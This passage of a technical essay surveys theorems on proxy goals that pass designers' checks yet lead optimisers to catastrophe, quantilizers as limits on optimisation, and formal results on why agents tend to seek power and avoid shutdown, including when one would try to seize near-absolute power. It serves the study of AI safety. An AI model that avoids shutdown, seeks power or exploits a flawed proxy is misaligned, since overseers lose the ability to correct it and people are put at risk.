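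Cross and colleagues call g η-catastrophic if, for every default and every optimiser, the expected value of f ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. If η is the lowest value any state has for people, g is catastrophic without qualification. The definition is demanding because a proxy that leads to disaster under only some optimisers doesn't count.

### Finite worlds

The first kind of world has finitely many states, and the functions f and g both take values between 0 and 1. The researchers' check ensures that f and g differ in at most a fraction β of the states.

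Theorem 4.1 covers the case in which people rate no state as a perfect 1 and don't rate all states equally. A catastrophic proxy then passes the check if and only if β is at least one divided by the number of states. If β is smaller, the proxy g can't differ from people's ratings f anywhere. Once β reaches that threshold, g can agree with f everywhere except at the worst state, which g rates at 1, so every optimiser ends up there.

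Theorem 4.2 allows for perfect states, provided that f takes at least three different values. A catastrophic proxy must disagree with people about every perfect state, because an optimiser could otherwise settle in one that both the proxy and people rate at 1. It must also overrate at least one bad state. So a catastrophic proxy can pass the check if and only if β is at least the number of perfect states plus one, divided by the total number of states. If 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the proxy must be wrong about at least 101 states, or 10.1%. A single error is enough if there are no perfect states.

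This protection works only because perfect states are rated 1, the top of the scale, so no proxy rating can be higher. If people rated the best 100 states at 0.99 instead, one wrong rating of 1 would again be enough.

### Two trains at a junction

Cross and colleagues illustrate Theorem 4.1 with an agent that controls two railway switches. Two trains approach a junction, and each can go straight or turn. An unnecessary turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

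| State | Value to people | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is wrong about one state in four, so it passes any check with β of at least 25%. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and the check would have to rule out an error in any of them.

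Suppose the crash has a default probability of 1% and each of the other states 33%, and a Boltzmann optimiser takes over.

| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected rating by the agent | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |

A little optimisation helps because the agent mostly moves probability away from the unnecessary turns, which it rates correctly. The agent also rates the crash 0.1 higher than the best state, but this matters only at higher power, because it multiplies the odds of a crash relative to the best state by exp(0.1·k), which is 2.7 at k = 10 and 148 at k = 50. People benefit most at about k = 9, and above about k = 25 they would be better off with no optimisation. The agent's own rating rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the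 decline.

### No safe level of power

The theorems describe what happens as k grows without limit, but they don't give the k at which harm begins. In the railway example, the crash becomes more likely than the best state at k = 10·ln(33), or about 35. If the crash had a default probability of one in a million and the other states about a third each, this threshold would be about 127. Making the crash 10,000 times rarer therefore raises the threshold less than fourfold. If the agent rated the crash at 0.91 instead of 1, the threshold would rise from 35 to 350. To calculate a safe k, designers would need to know how much the agent overrates the crash, and if they knew that, they could correct the rating. The type of optimiser also matters, since one that jumps to the top-rated state causes a crash at any power above zero.

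*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a principled limit on the optimisation of general-purpose AI. It claims that errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation always leave some gap between the intended goal and the one a system pursues. Justifying a limit is easier than deciding where to set it, as the railway numbers show.

Designers can get a guarantee that holds however powerful the agent is if they limit the size of the errors in its utility function. Tětek and colleagues' Theorem 9 shows that when the error is small in every state, a perfect maximiser's loss is small too. The railway agent rates three states exactly right and is as wrong as it could be about the fourth. If its rating of each state had to be within 0.05 of the human value, it could rate the crash at 0.05 at most, and a perfect maximiser would send both trains straight. Testing an agent on randomly chosen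 states can show that errors are rare, but showing that they are small everywhere would require tests that reach any state with a large error.

### A spike too thin to find

In the second kind of world, the state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, and values vary continuously between 0 and 1, reaching both. The researchers test states drawn from some probability distribution with a density, and the probability that f and g differ by more than α must be below β.

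Theorem 5.1 shows that a catastrophic proxy passes this test for every f, however small α and β are. Cross and colleagues construct one by slightly trimming the highest and lowest values of f, so that no state is rated at 1 any more. They then add a thin spike that reaches 1 at the worst state, and a thin dip to 0 somewhere else, because the proxy g has to reach 0 too. Suppose the world is a line of length 1, the researchers test points at random, and β is 0.001. The proxy passes if the spike and the dip each cover 0.0004 of the line. With 1,000 points, the researchers would have a 45% chance of missing both.

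If the tests always included the worst state, a completely catastrophic proxy couldn't pass. But a proxy with its spike right beside that state still could, and the value to people there can be arbitrarily close to zero.

The Boltzmann formula also implies that thin spikes are hard for a weak optimiser to reach, although Cross and colleagues don't discuss this. If all ratings lie between 0 and 1, the optimiser multiplies the default probability of any group of states by at most exp(k). A spike with a default probability of 0.0004 therefore has a probability of at most 0.3% at k = 2 and 6% at k = 5. At k = 10 the bound exceeds 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

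### The right attributes in the wrong proportions

The third kind of world addresses Neth's criticism. In it, people's values depend on a list of attributes, and the agent cares about all of them and always prefers more of each. Its goal may differ from people's values only in how it trades the attributes off against each other. Cross and colleagues call such a goal a tradeoff proxy.

The paper's example is an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. The possible combinations have a frontier, where neither attribute can rise unless the other falls. By Theorem 6.1, if the set of possible combinations is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the frontier is worth at most η to people.

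Suppose meals m and satisfaction s are non-negative and satisfy m² + s² ≤ 1, and people value the smaller of the two plus a tenth of their sum. The best point has both at 0.71 and is worth 0.85. An agent that maximises m + 0.01·s serves almost as many meals as possible to very unhappy customers, which is worth 0.11. It remains on the frontier, though, so it won't serve few meals and also make people unhappy, which would be worth nothing. A tradeoff proxy can be fully catastrophic only if some possible combination is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other, which Cross and colleagues find unnatural. It would be equally unnatural for every tradeoff proxy to be harmless, because the frontier would then have to contain no bad point.

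All these theorems show only that harmful proxies exist. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the proxy with the thin spike isn't a natural one. To find out how likely a harmful proxy is, we would need to know how often training produces each possible value function. Training seems to favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple depends on the language used to describe them.

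### Means treated as ends

Harmful proxies can arise from an ordinary way of learning goals. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study an agent that learns people's goals from their choices. Suppose a woman chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An agent that can't tell which is true may reward eating vegetables as an end when she values it only as a means to health.

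The example has three states. The common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal −1, and the terminal goal a large number M. From the common state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε at each step. It can stay there or go on to the terminal goal, after which it returns to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, while the worst stays at the instrumental goal and earns an average of −1.

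With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy earns 0.97 per step. If a proxy gives the instrumental goal a reward of 1 instead of −1, staying there forever earns a proxy reward of 1 per step, while moving on earns just under 1. A perfect maximiser of the proxy therefore stays, and gets the lowest possible average true reward.

This is consistent with the bound on small utility errors. The proxy is wrong by 2 in one state, so the bound limits the average loss per step to twice that, and the actual loss is 1.97. An error that is small relative to the whole scale can still be large relative to what is attainable. Here the error and the loss are both small on a scale from −1 to 100, but the terminal goal is so hard to reach that no policy earns more than 0.97, which makes 1.97 the largest possible loss.

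Marklund and colleagues define the mistake more generally as mixing a state's reward with its value, which includes the rewards people expect to follow. In the example with M = 100, a mixture of 3% value and 97% reward is enough to make the agent stay at the instrumental goal. They prove that a common method of learning from human choices can produce a mixture that is 100% value. This happens when people consider the future as they compare single steps, but the method assumes they consider only immediate rewards.

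Even weak optimisation does harm here. With the 3% mixture, the proxy assigns 1.00 per step to always moving on, 0 to staying in the common state and 1.94 to staying at the instrumental goal. The true values are 0.97, 0 and −1. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities over these three policies has a true average of about −0.01 at k = 0 and −0.41 at k = 1. On the railway, weak optimisation helped at first because the agent ranked most of the states correctly. Here the proxy ranks the worst policy first, and any increase in optimisation power lowers the true average.

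The theorem on slight mixtures applies only to the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever a large reward is hard to obtain repeatedly and an unrewarding step towards it is easy to repeat. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist that keeps asking patients who wash their hands compulsively to hold back for a minute, a step in real treatment, but never cures them. They expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix this, but another means treated as an end might then take its place.

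### How much a safe goal would have to specify

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's goals a proxy needs for a perfect optimiser to pursue it safely. Their answer concerns average performance, so it shows more than that a single bad proxy exists.

They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a randomly chosen goal would rearrange the world in some arbitrary way, which is likely to be disastrous. Let v be a level slightly above the average result of optimising a random goal, and let V be a safety threshold between v and the value of harmless ignorance. To keep a perfect optimiser at or above V on average, the proxy must contain at least

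D/p bits of information about people's goals.

Here D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one with probability v. The number p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent has of bringing about any particular outcome. Dividing by p makes the requirement much larger because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable, so identifying one safe outcome isn't enough.

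If V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. This is a lot of human feedback, but it is feasible to collect. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitively large, since specifying a single outcome (the whole record of what a coding agent will observe) might take terabytes, and millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. Their formula supports this only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare, because making v a thousand times smaller adds only about 5 bits to D.

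The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. In a second version, similar outcomes are grouped and all outcomes in a group share the same value. The formula keeps the same form. People's values may well have more structure than that, and the researchers leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

Marklund and colleagues then replace the perfect optimiser with Ortega and Braun's information-cost agent, which pursues the proxy reward and has λ in place of β. Its default policy chooses at random among the best policies available to somebody who knows nothing about the environment or the goal. If there is some chance that these policies differ in true quality, then for any information budget, however small, some proxy within the budget and some λ above zero do better than the default. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It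 doesn't provide a way to calculate λ, and it guarantees only that some suitable proxy exists, which may not be the one the designers have.

Developers already limit optimisation in similar ways. They often keep a language model close to its earlier version during further training, or stop the training early. Both methods also limit how much good the system can do.

### Quantilizers

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) separates the problem of giving an AI system the right objective from the problem of designing a system that avoids harm even if its objective is somewhat wrong. Taylor's quantilizer is an attempt at the second. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the quantilizer, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash.

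A quantilizer needs a default probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a human trader would be to take each one, and a number q between 0 and 1. It ranks all actions by its utility function and takes them from the top until their combined default probability is q, counting only part of the last one if necessary. It then picks an action at random from this group, in proportion to the default probabilities. With q = 0.1, it chooses randomly from the best tenth of what the default would do. With q = 1, it follows the default, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions to which the default gives nonzero probability.

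The probability Q(a) that it takes action a is never more than D(a)/q. So if c(a) is the harm done by action a, with c(a) ≥ 0, then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the default. If human traders cause a crash on one day in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one on at most one day in 10,000. The designers don't have to know what the harm is or how large the utility function's error about it is.

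No other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. To keep expected harm within 1/q times the default's for every possible kind of harm, a rule can't take any action more than 1/q times as often as the default does, since that action might be the harmful one. Within this limit, a rule maximises expected utility by taking the top-ranked actions as often as it can, as a quantilizer does.

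On the railway, with the crash again at a default probability of 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.34 sends both trains straight 97% of the time and causes a crash the other 3%. This outcome is worth 0.87 to people, compared with 0.82 for the Boltzmann optimiser at its best power. With q = 0.1, the probability of a crash rises to 10% and the value falls to 0.81, and with q = 0.01 the crash is certain. A quantilizer meets Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimiser if its power is defined as 1/q − 1, so their theorems apply to it as q approaches zero. They recommend quantilizers because a fixed q keeps the agent away from that limit.

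### Single actions and whole plans

Over a long run, the guarantee depends on what the quantilizer chooses. If it chooses each of T actions separately, it can make each one up to 1/q times as likely as it is under the default, so a particular sequence can become up to 1/qᵀ times as likely.

Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, each with a default probability of 0.1, and the agent rates each of them highest. The disaster's default probability is one in ten billion. If the agent applies q = 0.1 to each action separately, it will take all ten, and the disaster is certain. If it instead applies the same q to whole plans of ten actions, the probability is at most one in a billion. Choosing actions separately is less dangerous when the harm from each action doesn't depend on the others, because total expected harm then rises by a factor of at most 1/q.

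Quantilizing whole plans makes the agent less capable than quantilizing each step. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each step the default has an even chance of taking the better of two actions. Quantilizing each step with q = 0.5 gets all 20 right, but could make a harmful sequence about a million times as likely. Quantilizing the whole plan with q = 0.1 gets about 14 right on average, and could make a harmful sequence at most 10 times as likely. Getting all 20 right with a whole plan would require a q of about one in a million, which gives up the stronger guarantee.

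The whole-plan bound guarantees safety over a long horizon only if the default is safe over that same horizon. If the default has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster each day, its chance over 1,000 days is about 0.1%, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can have a chance as high as 10%.

### Does the default stay safe?

A quantilizer's safety depends on the default. If the default caused a disaster in 5% of runs, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause one every time. Designers can study the default before they add any optimisation, for example by recording what people do, and then choose q to suit it, but rare disasters are hard to measure. To be 95% confident that the default causes fewer than one disaster per million runs, they need about three million runs without one. A model that imitates people may also give some probability to actions that nobody would take, and a quantilizer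 with a small q can select those actions.

Another objection is that the quantilizer may build a stronger optimiser. A plan to build a maximiser with the same utility function would score highly, and nothing in the quantilizer's design requires the new agent to be limited by q. The bound covers this case, because harm done by the new agent counts as harm from the plan. If the default would build an uncontrolled maximiser in one plan out of a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so in at most one out of ten million. But over 100,000 plans, the chance could add up to about 1%. And if the default imitates AI researchers, whose job is to build stronger optimisers, the starting probability is far higher than one in a billion.

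## Power-seeking theorems for agents that are not optimal

The theorems on proxy goals show that a harmful goal can get past the designers' checks, but not what an agent with an unknown goal is likely to do. Another group of theorems concerns behaviour that many goals would lead to. Omohundro argued that agents with almost any goal would protect it from change. By similar reasoning, most of them should try to keep their options open and avoid being switched off, since a chess robot, for example, can't win games while it is off.

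### Power as average attainable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Their agent moves between finitely many states, always knows which state it is in, and gets a reward at each step that depends only on the state. They define the power of a state s as the most the agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

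Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Here V*(s) is the best attainable value from state s under reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in state s and can't change that. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average per step.

Suppose the reward of each state is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, its average reward. If the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one other and stay there, the current state's power is 2/3, the average of the larger of the two rewards. With k states to choose from, the power is k/(k + 1). If the agent can visit the second state but must return after every visit, the power is about 0.58 when γ = 0.99.

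### Counting the reward functions

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to permanent shutdown. The right corridor leads to three rooms, and the robot can stay in any one of them forever. With random rewards as before, the right corridor has a power of 3/4 and the left has a power of 1/2.

Suppose the four end states are worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 per step in some order, and ignore the corridors' rewards. Being off is worth the most in 6 of the 24 possible orderings, so a perfect maximiser goes left in those 6 and right in the other 18. Swapping the value of "off" with that of any of the three rooms turns each of the 6 into one of the 18, so each of the 6 produces three different orderings in which the maximiser goes right.

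Turner and colleagues generalise this count by taking any reward function and considering every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They say that "most" reward functions favour going right if, for every starting function, at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left.

The symmetry condition requires the futures available on the right to contain a copy of those available on the left. A future is a record of the discounted time the agent spends in each state. One set of futures contains a copy of another if swapping states in pairs turns every future in the second set into one in the first. At the fork, swapping the two corridors and swapping "off" with one of the rooms is enough. If an assignment of rewards to states makes left strictly better, the same swaps turn it into one that makes right strictly better, so right is strictly better under at least as many assignments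 as left is.

The number of reward orderings in which right is better depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the two corridors and four end states have the rewards 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in some order, which gives 720 orderings. At γ = 0, only the reward of the next corridor counts, and each side is better in 360 orderings. When γ is above 5/6, the smallest difference between end states outweighs the largest difference between corridors, because the robot stays in an end state forever but spends only one step in a corridor. Right is then better in 540 orderings.

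For agents that maximise average reward over an endless run, a weaker symmetry is enough, because the only states that matter are those where the agent can end up. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, an agent caught by a ghost can end up in only one final state, while an agent that stays alive can still reach thousands of others.

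An action that seeks more power in the formal sense can still be less likely to be optimal. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while another that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3.

### Power for an agent that doesn't know the best policy

It would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery just because some policy would have you buy the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore also define power for suboptimal agents. They replace the best attainable value with the value of the policy the agent would follow for each reward function, which is roughly the best policy it knows.

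In the example, the agent has 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ actions at each choice. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth end states.

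| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power on the left | Power on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The figures assume evenly spread random rewards and γ close to 1. By the original definition, going right seeks more power, but the agent that doesn't know the rare actions gains more power by going left. This agent can also gain power without moving, by learning more about its surroundings.

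The same limit weakens the robot's tendency to go right at the fork. If the robot can find only two of the three rooms, going right is better in 16 of the 24 orderings instead of 18. If it can find only one, going right is better in 12, so the robot has no overall tendency to avoid being switched off.

### Small errors of choice

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the optimal-policy result to ε-optimisers when ε is small enough, but the theorem concerns only whether such policies exist. The fork shows why ε has to be small compared with the discounted reward lost by choosing the wrong corridor. With γ = 0.99, that loss is almost 10, so a 0.01-optimiser goes the same way as a perfect maximiser in every ordering. If the rewards of the four end states instead differed by at most 0.0001 per step, the robot could go left in every ordering and still be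 a 0.01-optimiser.

### Redirecting the agent

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents be near-optimal. It treats an agent as any decision rule that takes a list of parameters, such as a reward for each state, and returns the probability of each outcome.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every list that makes A more likely than B has n rearrangements that make B more likely than A, with no overlap between the lists that different rearrangements produce. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least n times as many rearrangements then favour B as favour A. As before, the proof counts n lists that favour B for each list that favours A. At the fork, a perfect maximiser is threefold retargetable from "off" to the rooms.

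A Boltzmann agent can be redirected too. The table gives the robot's chance of going right in two cases. In the first, the robot chooses directly among the four end states by a Boltzmann policy with β = 10 and a uniform default. In the second, it applies the same policy to the choice between the two corridors and expects to pick the best room later.

| Value of being off | Orderings | Perfect maximiser | Boltzmann choice of end state | Boltzmann choice of corridor |
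|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 6 | 0% | 36% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 100% | 76% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 100% | 91% | 88% |
| 0.7 (worst) | 6 | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Average | 24 | 75% | 75% | 71% |

Both Boltzmann agents favour the right in the same 18 orderings as the perfect maximiser, but less strongly. For the agent that chooses a corridor, the average probability of going right falls to 53% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0. For the agent that chooses an end state, it is 75% at every β, because each end state has each value equally often across the 24 orderings. Lowering β makes this agent's choice depend less on its goal, but does not make it end up switched off more often on average.

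Redirection has no effect on a uniformly random agent. An agent that picks an end state at random goes right 75% of the time in every ordering, and one that picks a corridor at random goes right 50% of the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. They count the first as trivially retargetable because it always favours the larger set.

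Even a robot that minimises its reward has the same tendency. It goes left only when being off is worth the least, which is again 6 of the 24 orderings. Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for reward-minimising agents, satisficers, quantilizers with a uniform default, and any decision rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities. The tendency therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side and doesn't require the agent to be good at pursuing its goal.

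A default that favours shutdown can remove the lean, because the rule then no longer depends on expected utilities alone. As an example not from the paper, suppose the robot's default is to switch off 97% of the time and enter each room 1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 goes right at most 6% of the time. An information-cost agent with β = 10 goes right at most 24% of the time, so it favours switching off in all 24 orderings. With β = 20, it goes right 83% of the time when being off is worth the least, so a safe default protects the designers only if the agent doesn't optimise too strongly.

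### Which choices can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge* to show that how far changing the rewards can redirect an agent depends on the ability of the algorithm that trains it. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no rearrangement of the rewards could make it do so. A better algorithm might reach a few more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If its agent stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping their values makes the agent leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable in this way, and will therefore produce agents with stronger power-seeking tendencies.

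Whether an agent tends to stay alive also depends on whether it chooses among outcomes or among immediate moves. Suppose a player has five possible moves and will die unless it picks the one that takes it down a ladder. A decision rule based only on rewards for moves will pick one of the other four under most parameter settings, and the player will die. A rule that can be redirected among later outcomes will pick the ladder under most settings, because nearly all of those outcomes require the player to be alive. A very short-sighted agent can therefore have the opposite tendency from a far-sighted one. Turner and Tadepalli consider agents less worrying, but also less useful, if they can be redirected only among moves.

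### Goals that training leaves open

Training selects for good behaviour, so a trained agent's goal isn't a random pick from all reward functions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that the agent learns a reward function under which everything it does in training is optimal, and they call the set of all such functions the training-compatible goal set.

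This set can be large. Researchers trained agents in the video game *CoinRun* on levels where the coin was always at the end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end fit the training equally well. When they moved the coin, the agents ran to the end instead of to the coin.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else. Shutting down gives the reward of the off state once. Otherwise, the agent can reach n states to which it can keep returning, and the discount factor is high enough for the expected discounted number of visits, N, to be more than one for each of them. The proof has three steps:

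1. If shutting down is optimal, the reward for being off is at least N times the reward of any such state, and so is higher.
2. Swap these two rewards. The agent can now collect the higher reward repeatedly, so it no longer shuts down.
3. The agent never visited either state in training. The swap therefore doesn't affect what was optimal there, and the new reward function is still in the training-compatible set.

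There are n such swaps, so the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals. With three rooms, that is 75%, and with 99 it is 99%. The true share can be much higher. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the four end states are worth 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The best room then yields around 90 or more in total, while being off yields at most 1, so the robot avoids shutdown in all 24 orderings.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. They assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is chosen at random from the goals compatible with its training rewards. They also assume finitely many states and actions, a high discount factor and nonnegative rewards. If rewards could be negative, an agent that expected a reward of -1 at every step would prefer to be shut down. The last assumption is that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it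 visited in training.

The last assumption, together with the random choice of goal, rules out most of what people mean by generalisation. Suppose designers train a robot to accept shutdown in a thousand situations. In the next situation, being off is a new state, and under the theorem it is no more likely to have a high reward than any other new state. A robot that had learned to value being off when asked would behave differently. The *CoinRun* agents carried something over from training, though not what the designers wanted. If their goals had assigned rewards to new states at random, the agents would have had no reason to head for the end of the level so consistently.

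The agent in this theorem also plans perfectly for the goal it has learned, so the result extends the theory to agents whose goals are unknown but not to agents that choose badly.

### What "most reward functions" leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting rearrangements treats them all as equally likely, although some may be far likelier in practice. Designers who want the robot to accept shutdown need one of the 6 orderings in which being off is worth the most, and they can get one by giving that state a high enough reward. The 18 other orderings don't make this harder. Turner and colleagues reply that specifying a reward function that avoids bad power-seeking may be hard in realistic cases, but their theorems don't establish this. Turner and Tadepalli add that training with a reward function doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to maximise it.

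Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that other philosophers have also raised doubts. Gallow accepts that some goals are useful for most purposes but doubts that power is one of them, and Thorstad argues that the formal results don't support worries about catastrophe. Tarsney objects that the existing theorems assume particular kinds of environment and goals that take the form of a discounted sum of rewards. He asks what remains true without these assumptions.

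### What holds for almost any goal

Tarsney's agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes, and it maximises expected utility over those outcomes. Its options at any point are the lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about. Tarsney represents ignorance of the agent's goal by a random utility function that meets three conditions: swapping utilities between outcomes does not make a function more or less likely, no range of functions is ruled out in advance, and the agent is almost never indifferent among all outcomes.

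He then compares two situations using four definitions of greater power.

| The more powerful situation offers | How likely the agent is to choose it |
|---|---|
| All the lotteries of the other, and more | More likely than not |
| All the lotteries of the other, with room to shift each a little in every direction | Almost certain |
| All the lotteries of the other after relabelling outcomes, and more | At least as likely as not |
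| The same after relabelling, with room to shift each in every direction | More likely than not |

The second definition gives the strongest result because an agent that isn't indifferent can always gain by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Extra money or computing power might let an agent do this. Real options rarely meet this definition or the first, since choosing one thing usually means giving up another.

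Relabelling makes more comparisons possible, but an extra option may then not make a path more likely to be chosen. Suppose going up gives outcomes X, Y and Z the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Going down offers more by the third definition. But agents that prefer X to Y go up and those that prefer Y to X go down, and the two preferences are equally likely, so going down is no more likely than going up. The second lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

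Tarsney doesn't analyze imperfect agents, but his strongest result depends on perfect choice. If the more powerful situation is better by only 0.001, a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 chooses it 50.25% of the time instead of almost always. It still favors power whatever its goal, but so slightly that an observer would hardly notice.

### When nobody can say which option has more power

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are two situations with the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving the other three with probability 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise one outcome to probability 1/2, leaving the other three with probability 1/6 each.

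An agent that is easy to please rates one outcome at 0 and the other three at 1. It expects 1 from eliminating the bad outcome and 5/6 from making a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please rates one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. It expects 1/3 from eliminating a bad outcome and 1/2 from making the good one more likely. Which situation attracts more agents therefore depends on how common each type is, and we can't infer that from not knowing the agents' goals.

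Tarsney also gives no general figures for how much more likely an agent is to choose power. An agent might dislike seeking power, and one agent's power need not reduce another's. If each of several friends would accept any pizza that another suggested, each has complete power over which pizza they order. Agents that want different things and won't defer to each other are more likely to compete for power, but Tarsney leaves a formal account of this to future work.

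Tarsney expects the argument to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No maximiser can do better than absolute power, and nearly absolute power is worth almost as much. Suppose an agent rates its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and successfully seizing power would give it a 0.99 probability of the best. If failure would bring the worst outcome and the agent's expected utility is otherwise 0.1, it makes the attempt whenever the chance of success is above about 10%. If it already expects 0.95, it needs a chance of about 96%. Tarsney thinks the argument may not predict much about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for anything close to absolute power and seeking power is risky.

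## Agreeing on values and accepting shutdown with limited computation

In the power-seeking theorems, the agent's goal is given. Designers could instead have people and an AI system exchange views until they agree on what is valuable. If agreement takes too long, designers could settle for a system that lets people switch it off when they disagree with it. Researchers have proved theorems about both options for agents with limited computation, and a more recent result covers people who make imperfect choices.

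### Agreement through conversation

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two rational agents who started from the same beliefs (a common prior) can't knowingly disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, the two estimates must be equal.

Suppose the world is in one of nine equally likely states, and a plan is worth 1 in states 3 and 4 and 0 in the others. A person can tell only whether the state is among 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. An AI system can tell only whether it is among 1–4, among 5–8, or 9. Each knows what the other can distinguish. If the true state is 1, the person values the plan at 1/3 and the AI values it at 1/2. When the AI announces 1/2, the person learns that the state is among 1–4. If the state were 4, the person would now value the plan at 1. The person repeats 1/3, so the AI rules out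 state 4 and also arrives at 1/3. They now agree on 1/3, although the plan is worth 0 in state 1.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) builds on a result by Scott Aaronson about how many messages two agents need to exchange to agree. Agents with a common prior need at most a constant times 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 times the constant, regardless of how many states the world has.

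### Many values and no common prior

An AI system and its users may well start from different beliefs, so Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the assumption of a common prior. He considers N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has D possible states and its own objective, which gives every state a score between 0 and 1. Each objective represents a value the agents have to agree on, so M is also the number of values. The agents reach ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement if, for every task and every pair of agents, the two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ. Each agent calculates its expected score from its own prior and what it has learned.

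By Proposition 1, there are objectives and priors for which every possible way of communicating takes at least

M · N² · log(1/ε) bits,

times a constant, even if the agents can compute anything. With 10 values, 5 agents and ε = 0.01, this is about 1,700 bits times the constant. Doubling the number of values doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Making ε ten times smaller raises it by only half.

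Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. The formula supports this only if the number of values is astronomically large. For a million values and five agents, the bound is about 21 megabytes, which a computer can easily handle. In Nayebi's example of an impossible case, every state has a separate objective. If each state has 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ states, and nobody could communicate that many objectives.

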